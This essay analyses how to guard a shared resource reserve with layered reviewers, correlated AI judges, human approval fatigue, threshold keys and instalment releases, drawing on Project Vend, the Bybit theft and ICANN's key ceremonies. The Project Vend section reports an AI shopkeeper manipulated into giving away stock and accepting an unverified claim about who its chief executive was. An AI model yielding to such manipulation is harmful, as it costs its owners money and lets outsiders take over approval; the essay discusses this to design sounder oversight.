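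Some requests should go to a higher level of approval whatever their size, such as a first payment to a new supplier or a commitment that renews every month. Reviewers may also need more choices than yes or no. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an Amazon product with two kinds of human check. In the first, a person confirms the proposed action. In the second, the person can change it first, so a reviewer could cut a request from 60 units to 30 instead of refusing it.

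### What a second reviewer adds

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two ways of choosing projects when reviewers sometimes accept bad ones and reject good ones. In a hierarchy, a project needs two approvals in a row, while in a "polyarchy" either of two firms can accept it. If the reviewers are equally good in both, the hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects but also fewer good ones.

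Suppose each reviewer passes 20% of bad requests and 90% of good ones, and the reviewers make their mistakes independently. If two reviewers must both approve a request, they pass 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of bad requests and 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of good ones.

| Arrangement | Bad requests that pass | Good requests that pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One reviewer | 20% | 90% |
| Two in a row | 4% | 81% |
| Three in a row | 0.8% | 73% |
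| Either of two | 36% | 99% |
| Any two of three | 10% | 97% |

Whether the second reviewer is worth having depends on how many requests are bad and how much harm they do. Let α be the share of requests that are good, G the gain from granting a good one and L the loss from granting a bad one. If a reviewer passes a fraction g of good requests and b of bad ones, the second reviewer helps when

(1 − α) × L × b(1 − b) > α × G × g(1 − g)

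The left side is the loss avoided on bad requests that the first reviewer passes and the second stops, and the right side is the gain lost on good requests that the second reviewer refuses. Sah and Stiglitz derived the same comparison for choosing between a hierarchy and a polyarchy.

If 80 of every 100 requests are good, a second reviewer stops 3.2 bad grants and 7.2 good ones, which is worthwhile if a bad grant loses more than 2.25 times what a good one gains. A third reviewer stops only 0.64 more bad grants and 6.5 more good ones, so the loss would have to be about ten times the gain. An organisation should therefore add reviewers only for grants that could do serious damage, such as large payments it couldn't get back.

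Reviewers may also judge differently once they know that someone else is checking. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, reviewers in a hierarchy sensibly apply a looser standard than separate firms do, and this can improve the results. If two reviewers loosen their standard and each pass 30% of bad requests and 95% of good ones, together they pass 9% of the bad and 90% of the good. They pass less than half as many bad requests as one strict reviewer would, and refuse no more good ones. But if they rely on each other too much and each passes 45% of bad requests, together they pass 20%, as many as one strict reviewer.

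Voting avoids some of the trade-off. If any two of three reviewers can approve a request, they pass 10% of bad requests and 97% of good ones, both better than one reviewer alone. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) works out how large such groups should be and how much agreement they should require when each review has a cost.

### Reviewers that make the same mistakes

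All these figures assume independent mistakes. If two reviewers make identical mistakes, the second changes nothing and 20% of bad requests still pass. If they judge 60% of cases identically and the rest independently, the share that passes is

0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 4% = 13.6%

The second reviewer then stops about a third of the bad requests that got past the first, instead of four fifths. More generally, if ρ is the correlation between the two reviewers' mistakes on bad requests, the pair passes a share of

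b² + ρb(1 − b)

Judging 60% of cases identically is the same as a correlation of 0.6.

AI reviewers may well be that similar. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed somewhat more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

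The formula should use how often two reviewers are wrong about the same request, not that 60%. A reviewer either approves or refuses, so there is only one way to be wrong about a given request, and two reviewers who are both wrong about it always agree.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how closely models' errors were correlated when they chose the better of two responses. The errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average correlation of 0.56 on one dataset and 0.60 on another. On the first, the models were right 91–93% of the time but made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On the second, their majority vote was right 68% of the time, compared with an average of 71% for the individual models. If their mistakes on bad spending requests were as closely correlated, two of them would pass about 13% of those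 requests.

A weaker model's mistakes would be more independent of the first reviewer's, but there would be more of them. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones, though the small models were right only 66% of the time. Suppose a small model reviews whatever the first reviewer approves, and passes 34% of bad requests and 66% of good ones. Together the two would pass about 8% of bad requests, but only 60% of good ones.

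The evidence on buying models from several companies is mixed. Hossain and colleagues found nearly the same correlation between leading models from different companies as between models from one company. But *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 AI judges to check product data for online shops, reports a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. In the formula, the lower correlation would reduce the share of bad requests that pass from 12.5% to 9.4%. This is a useful gain, but 9.4% is still more than twice the 4% for independent reviewers.

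Adding many more AI reviewers helps little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The nine were worth about two independent votes, and the best single model did as well as the panel or better. All nine gave the same answer in 319 of 1,000 cases, and 29 of those answers were wrong. If the models had been independent, a unanimous answer would almost never have been wrong. The task may explain some of this, since people also disagree about many of the sentences. Still, owners shouldn't assume that a unanimous approval by nine AIs is almost certainly right.

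### The shopkeeper and its manager

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a shop run by an AI called Claudius. In the project's second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs gave Claudius newer models, better tools and a chief executive called Seymour Cash, an AI agent on the same underlying model. Seymour Cash set sales targets and told Claudius to get its approval for every financial decision.

Discounts fell by about 80%, and the shop gave away half as many items. Seymour Cash, the chief executive, refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat a customer leniently but approved about eight times as many, or roughly 89% of the total. Meanwhile, refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these gave up the full price rather than part of it, as a discount does. Anthropic doesn't give the amounts, so the net effect is unclear, but it thinks the shop may have become profitable despite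 its chief executive.

Spending from a reserve could escape review in the same way. If reviewers check token grants closely but approve GPU time freely, teams will ask for GPU time. Owners should therefore also limit the total value a team can draw in all forms.

Anthropic writes that the two agents had many of the same blind spots because they ran on the same model. For example, an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

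The chief executive's position was itself insecure. During a vote on the chief executive's name, an employee claimed that a whole part of the company had voted for a name suggested by a colleague, Mihir. Claudius accepted this without evidence. After the name changed again, Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected the actual chief executive, and the people running the experiment had to take back control. An organisation that uses layered approval should keep its list of approvers where neither the requesters nor the AIs can change it, because someone who can appoint the approver can get bad requests approved.

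Procedures helped more than the manager did. Anthropic prompted Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering a request for a new product. Its prices went up and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic. This was probably because the check gave Claudius new information, while the manager mostly applied the same judgement again. This suggests that a reserve's reviewer should look up what a team's last rerun used before approving another.

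Project Vend wasn't a controlled experiment, because the models, tools and instructions all changed during the second phase and employees grew tired of pressing for deals. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* tried the setups from both phases and got plenty of free stock. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1313*, which summarises the newspaper's report, lists prices repeatedly set to zero, inappropriate purchases and losses larger than the initial budget.

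### People who approve almost everything

A human reviewer doesn't share the AI's model, but people who see many requests from an AI approve nearly all of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93% and attributed it to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

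Most prompts are for safe commands, so a high approval rate isn't bad in itself. To test whether people notice dangerous commands, Anthropic ran a study with 1,053 paid testers and replaced one prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, and an automated AI check caught 89%. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

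The AI check missed 116 commands, and the testers refused only 6 of those, so 110 would still have passed if every command had needed both approvals. Reviewers with the testers' overall catch rate, but whose mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, would have stopped about 16 of the 116, so the testers seem to have been weakest on the commands the AI also missed.

Anthropic sells the automated check, and the testers weren't working on their own projects. A finance officer who answers for the reserve would probably be more careful than they were. But if a first reviewer approved 20% of bad requests and a second, human layer caught only 13.6% of those, about 17% of bad requests would still be approved, and every team would have to wait for the extra approval.

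Asking people to write the rules in advance doesn't necessarily help. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people who supervised an agent through a simulated day in which 7 of its 18 actions went beyond its task. One group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, including spending money, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent asked, they approved most of the overreach, and they blocked about 20 percentage points less of it than people who reviewed every action separately. A spending policy that refers everything to the finance director would likewise leave the director to make every decision in a hurry.

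Many people stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents working with users' files, and 80 of them involved users who had switched to automatic approval. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews when they were short of time. According to the study, repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than trust. An AI reviewer that learned from a tired committee's past decisions would approve too much.

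So a human layer may work better if it has fewer requests to review. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches that conclusion by modelling a reviewer who tires, though it did not test people. The 16 teams' eight requests a week wouldn't exhaust anyone the way 50 prompts in a session might. But if each team ran ten agents and each agent made one request a day, a person would face 160 requests a day, which would take two hours and 40 minutes at one minute each.

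People also seem to pay more attention to plans than to single steps. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of its permission requests. They may reject a plan because they want a different design, not because it is unsafe, but they have at least considered it. A committee could therefore approve a project's whole draw on the reserve once, say 60 units over three weeks, and let software enforce that total. Owners could add a few bad requests to the queue, as Anthropic did, to see how many the committee catches.

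### What the queue does to the reserve

Users who get tired of approvals find ways to avoid them. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off. A team that can't switch off the organisation's reviewers can still keep enough units of its own that it rarely needs their approval.

The time that approval takes determines how much a team needs. Suppose surprises arrive evenly through a five-day week of 40 hours, and are unrelated from one hour to the next. A team that waits a fraction t of the week for an answer has to cover its own overruns in the meantime. For the same two standard deviations of cover, it needs

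40 × √t units

| Time to approve | Private reserve per team | Private reserves of all 16 teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One hour | 6 | 101 |
| One day | 18 | 286 |
| Two days | 25 | 405 |
| The whole week | 40 | 640 |

With a two-day wait, the private reserves and the 160-unit pool together come to 565 units, not far below the 640 that the teams held before pooling. Once the wait reaches about 2.8 days, pooling saves nothing. The pool could be a little smaller, since the private reserves cover part of the same overruns, but most of the saving would still be lost. The private reserves aren't hoarding as long as teams actually face the delay. They may become hoarding if the organisation speeds up approval and the teams keep the units anyway, especially if the units are hidden in padded forecasts.

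Wrongly refused requests have a similar effect. A team exceeds its forecast in about 26 weeks a year. If two independent reviewers together refuse 19% of good requests, the team goes short about five times a year even when the pool is full, and with three reviewers about seven times. With its own reserve of 40 units, it would go short about once a year. Even an honest team that compared these figures would want its reserve back.

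An appeal could rescue many refused requests. If a second pair of independent reviewers considered every refused request, 96% of good requests and 8% of bad ones would pass, both better than with a single reviewer. But the second pair may repeat the first pair's mistakes. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. Around 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, whereas random rankings would have excluded about 0.3%. Some of these applicants were probably poor matches for the job, but a good applicant whom one model underrates may do no better with the next. A team should therefore be able to appeal to a person, or at least add new evidence.

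Faster approval of small requests would remove much of the reason for private reserves. Suppose a team can draw 20 units immediately but must wait two days for more. It then needs only about 5 units of its own, and the 16 teams together need about 85 instead of 405. Reviewers can check a sample of these small grants afterwards and withdraw the privilege from teams that misuse it.

However, if all 16 teams drew their 20 units, they would take 320, twice what the pool holds. The daily limit on total grants would therefore have to cover automatic grants too, and once the teams reached it, even small requests would have to queue. That would happen mostly in weeks when many teams ran over together, so approval would be slowest in the weeks when teams most needed extra units.

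## Split custody of the reserve

Reviewers protect the reserve only if nobody can move units without their approval. Split custody builds this requirement into the mechanism for moving units. In one design, the organisation keeps a single stock that moves only when *m* of *n* holders of a shared key act together, which makes the whole stock harder to steal. In another, it divides the stock among the holders, which limits how much one thief can take.

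### How a threshold key works

A single accident can destroy a key stored in only one place, but every extra copy gives thieves another chance to steal it. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) addresses this problem by treating the key as a number and splitting it into *n* pieces. Any *m* pieces are enough to rebuild the key, and *m* − 1 pieces reveal nothing about it.

Suppose the key is 7 and any two of three holders should be able to rebuild it. Draw a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as

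y = 7 + 3x

and give the holders its heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two points fix the line, so two holders can trace it back to the axis and read off 7. One holder has a single point, and lines through that point cross the axis at every possible height. If three holders must agree, a curve that takes three points to fix replaces the line. Real systems use remainders after division by a large prime number, which makes every possible key equally likely for anyone with too few pieces.

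Physical locks are an impractical way to require that several people be present. Shamir cites a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. They would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. With a threshold key, each scientist carries one piece, no longer than the key itself.

Shamir's business example is a company that signs its cheques digitally. Each executive has a card with one piece of the signing key. The signing machine accepts any three cards, rebuilds the key to sign the cheque, then destroys it. A dishonest executive would need two accomplices to forge a cheque. The company could also give its president three pieces, but a corrupt president could then forge cheques alone.

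A threshold key can guard cryptocurrency directly, because whoever has the key can move the money. Compute is different because a cloud provider records each customer's quota and changes it at the request of an authorised account. An organisation can split the credential for that account, or have software require two approvals before it raises a limit. Software is easier to set up, but anyone who can edit the approval rule can get around it, so editing the rule should take at least as many approvals as raising a limit. The provider's support staff may be able to restore access if the holders lose their keys, but a thief could also try to persuade those staff to give them access.

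### Theft against lockout

Suppose each holder is corrupt 5% of the time and, separately, unavailable 5% of the time. Corrupt here includes holders whom someone has fooled or hacked. If two of three must agree, theft requires at least two corrupt holders, which has a probability of

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

A lockout requires two unavailable holders, so it has the same probability.

| Holders who must agree | Theft | Lockout | Theft if one point of the 5% is a shared fault |
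| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One holder alone | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Two of three | 0.7% | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| Three of three | 0.01% | 14% | 1.0% |
| Three of five | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.1% |

Requiring all three holders to sign nearly eliminates theft but locks the owners out 14% of the time. It also gives every holder a veto, which Shamir warned can paralyse a group. If corrupt holders refuse to sign whenever that suits them, the risk of lockout rises to 2.7% when two of the three must sign and to 26% when all three must.

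The last column assumes that a common-cause failure accounts for one percentage point of each holder's 5%. With independent holders, moving from two of three to three of five cuts the risk of theft by a factor of six. With the shared fault, the risk falls only from 1.5% to 1.1%, and adding more holders can't bring it below 1%.

### Three signatures and one display

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korean hackers. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reports that the wallet required at least three signatures. The required signers all approved the transaction, thinking it was a routine internal transfer, because they all relied on one display that the attackers had falsified.

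Bybit (2025) wrote that the attackers could "totally deceive signers" and stressed that investigators had found no breach of its own systems. The display was part of another company's software, but Bybit had accepted an arrangement in which one false display could mislead every signer.

The signers might have caught the fraud by verifying the transaction's full details on their own signing devices. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* quotes an investigator who said they approved the transaction without doing so. Rivas and colleagues point out that the underlying data was hard for people to read, so this check would have been difficult. Bybit's AI system, which screened withdrawals for suspicious patterns, did not stop the theft either.

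Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* recommends a second check of each transaction on a separate, secure computer. The security firm had to guess at some of Bybit's practices, but arithmetic supports the advice. If all the signers use one display that is false 1% of the time, they will all be deceived 1% of the time, however many there are. If three signers use separate displays with the same risk, and two must approve, at least two will be deceived only about 0.03% of the time.

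Three AI holders that all read the allocator's summary of a request are in the same position as Bybit's signers. Each should fetch the original request itself and check the amount and the recipient against a separate record.

A theft in November 2026 showed that splitting a key among many holders can add little protection. White's *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise* reports that Chainflip, a service for swapping cryptocurrencies, split its key among 150 holders, required 100 of them to sign, and changed the key every three days. If each holder had an independent 5% chance of being corrupt, the chance of 100 being corrupt at once would be practically zero. But the holders' machines ran some of the same software, and a flaw in it exposed their pieces of the key. Onchain Diary's *Chainflip*, which draws on the company's report, puts the loss at about $12.6 million. Frequent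 key changes help against a thief who collects pieces slowly, but this attack began only a day before the theft.

### The cryptologists' election

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), many of whose members study systems like these, had the opposite problem in its 2025 election. Software encrypted the votes, and three trustees each held part of the key for decrypting the result. According to the association's statement, reproduced in *When your security is too secure* (Gutmann, 2025), all three had to take part so that no two could collude to read votes or decide the outcome. One trustee then lost a key, in what the IACR called "an honest but unfortunate human mistake", and nobody could recover the result.

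heise online's *WTF* comments that the cryptologists seem to have considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out. They had to repeat a month of voting for seven posts. The IACR switched to two of three trustees for the new vote, replaced the trustee and promised written procedures, as DIGIT reports. Two trustees could now collude, but one lost key could no longer ruin the election.

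An association can hold a second election, but an organisation that lost the only key to a cryptocurrency reserve would lose the reserve. If a bank or cloud provider held the reserve, it could probably restore the organisation's access. A strict rule such as three of three, which requires all three keyholders to approve, is therefore more dangerous for assets that nobody else can unlock.

Lost keys also accumulate if nobody checks. If each of three holders has a 5% chance of losing a key in any year, there is a 5.5% chance that at least two lose theirs within three years. If the owners check every year and replace missing keys, the risk falls to about 2.2%. The same figures apply to stolen pieces. Shamir's scheme lets the owners issue a new set of pieces for the same key, and old pieces don't work with new ones.

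### The keys to the internet's root

The internet's root name servers sit at the top of the directory that turns names into numerical addresses. Digital signatures let other computers detect forged entries, and those signatures depend on one master key. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the directory, holds a ceremony four times a year to use the key. The sixtieth took place in California in February 2026, and IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 60* (2026) offers the script, camera footage and logs to anyone who wants to check them. (IANA is the part of ICANN's operation that manages the root.)

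IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) sets out who must be present when the root zone's signing key is used. One safe holds the device that stores the signing key, and another holds deposit boxes containing the credentials that activate it. Different people know the combinations to the two safes. Each of two sites has seven officers from outside ICANN, who each hold the physical key to one box, and at least three of them must attend a signing. An administrator has to turn a second key in every box. In APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), one outside representative describes inspecting seals and serial numbers as well as holding a key.

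Seven other people hold pieces of a key that protects the backups, and recovery takes five of them. On the 5% figures, requiring three of seven gives a 0.4% risk of theft and almost no risk of lockout, and requiring five of seven swaps those risks. This makes sense because signings have to happen every quarter, while IANA should rarely need the backups. The real risk of theft should be lower, because corrupt officers would still have to get into the safes.

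The procedure also gives participants a second source of information, which Bybit's signers lacked. Before a signing, staff compute a short fingerprint of the file and confirm it by phone or another separate channel with the organisation that sent the file.

Two problems in early 2020 tested these arrangements. First, a safe wouldn't open, and ICANN postponed a ceremony while a locksmith spent two working days drilling out the lock, as The Register (2020) reported. Then the pandemic kept the officers from travelling to the next ceremony. Four of them sent their keys to ICANN, and staff stood in for them, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020). Signing continued, but for one ceremony ICANN's own employees held keys that outsiders were supposed to hold. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* explains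 that the keys went to different employees and that the officers watched remotely.

A reserve couldn't make every grant this way, since ICANN starts planning each ceremony six months ahead. But an organisation could use a lighter version for its rarest and largest decisions, such as replacing the allocator. It could also name substitute holders in advance.

### People and models as holders

The allocator should not hold a key, because anyone who persuaded it would already have one of the approvals. Other AIs could hold keys, since they can respond at any hour and don't get tired. But even models from different companies share many errors, so two AI key holders may offer little more protection than one.

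Suppose an organisation gives keys to two AIs and one person, and requires two of the three keys to release the reserve. If each holder has a 5% chance of failing and the AIs always fail together, the risk of theft is 5%, the same as with a single holder. With one AI and two people, the risk is 0.7%, as long as the people fail independently. The main reason to add AI holders is availability, and the organisation should count AIs that share a model, instructions or data as one holder.

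People also have weaknesses as key-holders. Someone who works 40 hours a week is away 76% of the time, and a signature from a finance officer who is tired of approving requests adds little protection. Both are reasons to ask people for only a few decisions about large amounts and let software handle the small grants.

### Release in instalments

The root ceremonies already work like this. At each one, the officers approve signatures for a single quarter, divided into nine slots of about ten days. Each signature is valid for 21 days, so the officers' authorization expires unless they meet again.

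The owners of the 160-unit pool could put it under split custody and give the allocator a working balance. Each morning, two holders would check where the previous day's units went and top the balance up to 80. If someone captured the allocator overnight, it could lose at most 80 units before the holders checked. With only a daily limit, it could lose the other 80 the next day.

A smaller balance is safer but runs out more often. If needs are unrelated from one day to the next, the teams' combined need has a standard deviation of about 36 units a day. A balance of 80 runs short on 1.3% of working days, or about three a year. A balance of 40 halves the possible loss but runs short on 13% of days, or about 33 a year, and each time the holders have to approve an extra release.

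Instalments also make missed meetings more harmful. Domain Incite (2020) explained that checks on the root's signatures would have begun to fail in July 2020 without a successful ceremony. ICANN avoided this by approving nine months of signatures at one meeting instead of three months. If the reserve's holders were going to be away for three working days, they would have to release about 139 units, most of the pool, to give the same cover as 80 units for one day.

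The owners could approve several instalments in advance and keep each one locked until its date, instead of releasing everything at once. In emergencies, IANA similarly has to store signatures for later periods securely until it needs them. If anything looked wrong in the meantime, the owners could cancel the remaining instalments.

A delay serves the same purpose for large single payments. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* argues that delays on large withdrawals would have given Bybit time to review the transfer and freeze the money. Speed mattered even more on 29 October 2026, when thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. Donnelly's *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (2026) reports that Binance's own systems signed the transactions and that most of the money left in about twenty minutes. Exchanges let software sign such payments without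 a person so that customers can withdraw quickly, but an internal reserve seldom has to pay out large sums that fast.

### A recall the allocator cannot refuse

Instalments also make most recalls easy to enforce. Suppose the owners want 60 units back when the allocator has a balance of 80 and the holders have the other 80. The owners can take all 60 from the holders without asking the allocator, so it doesn't matter whether the allocator would have refused.

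Units the allocator has already granted are harder to get back. The owners can keep the compute quota in their own account and give teams permission to use it until a set date. They can then recall the unused part by lowering the limit. They can also keep money in their bank account until a supplier's bill is due. But they can't recover compute that a team has already used.

A recall should need fewer approvals than a grant. The owners might require two of three holders to approve a grant but let any one holder recall units, provided that recalled units can go only to an owners' account fixed in advance. An impostor who forged a recall would then gain nothing, but could still disrupt the teams' work, as could a corrupt holder. The chance that at least one of the three holders is corrupt is 14%. A recall by one holder could therefore lapse after two days unless a second holder confirmed it.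 Changing the fixed account would need every safeguard the organisation has, since a thief who could change it would need only one holder to empty the reserve.

Whether owners can recall a reserve also depends on the kind of asset it holds. About 44% of the money stolen from Binance was frozen within a day or so, but Donnelly reports that the thieves had $3.33 billion in assets that nobody can freeze. Owners who want to be able to recall a reserve should keep it in bank balances and quotas wherever they can.

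They should also be able to undo a change of holders. ICANN began signing with a new root key on 11 October 2026 and plans to revoke the old one on 11 January 2027, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the company that runs Japan's .jp domain. Until then, IANA can postpone or reverse the change, and the February ceremony had already produced signatures for reversing it. An organisation that replaces its key-holders could likewise keep the old keys usable for a few weeks, unless it suspects that a key has been stolen.

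### Dividing the stock

Threshold keys leave the 160 units in one pool, so the organisation keeps the whole saving from pooling. Dividing the pool gives some of it back. If the 16 teams form *g* equal groups, each with its own pool, and their needs are unrelated, the total they must hold is

160 × √g

Two separate pools need 226 units in total, four need 320 and eight need 453. Splitting the reserve into four pools therefore loses a third of the 480 units that full pooling saves, but it reduces the largest single stock from 160 units to 80. Splitting loses less of the saving when teams' needs rise and fall together. At a correlation of 0.3, one pool needs 375 units and four pools need 441.

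The table compares the risk of theft for unrelated needs, treating 5% as each holder's annual risk and assuming that holders fail independently.

| Arrangement | Total held | Expected loss a year | Chance of losing at least 160 units |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One pool, one holder | 160 | 8 | 5% |
| One pool, two of three holders | 160 | 1.2 | 0.7% |
| Four pools, one holder each | 320 | 16 | 1.4% |
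| Four pools, two of three holders each | 320 | 2.3 | 0.03% |
| 16 separate reserves | 640 | 32 | 0.7% |

A single pool with a two-of-three key is as unlikely to lose 160 units as 16 separate reserves are, and it holds a quarter as much in total. Four pools, each with its own two-of-three key, protect even better against large losses, but they need twelve holders, and it is hard to find twelve who don't share software, instructions or a manager. If one fault corrupts all twelve, the organisation loses 320 units, compared with 160 from a single pool.

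The owners can also divide the 160 units into four parts of 40 and let every team apply to every holder. The total stays at 160 because no group of teams needs its own cover, and one corrupt holder can lose only 40. But a team that one holder refuses can try the next. If each holder independently approves 20% of bad requests, a team willing to ask all four will get a bad request approved 59% of the time. The holders would need a shared list of refused requests and a rule that a team can't ask again without new evidence.
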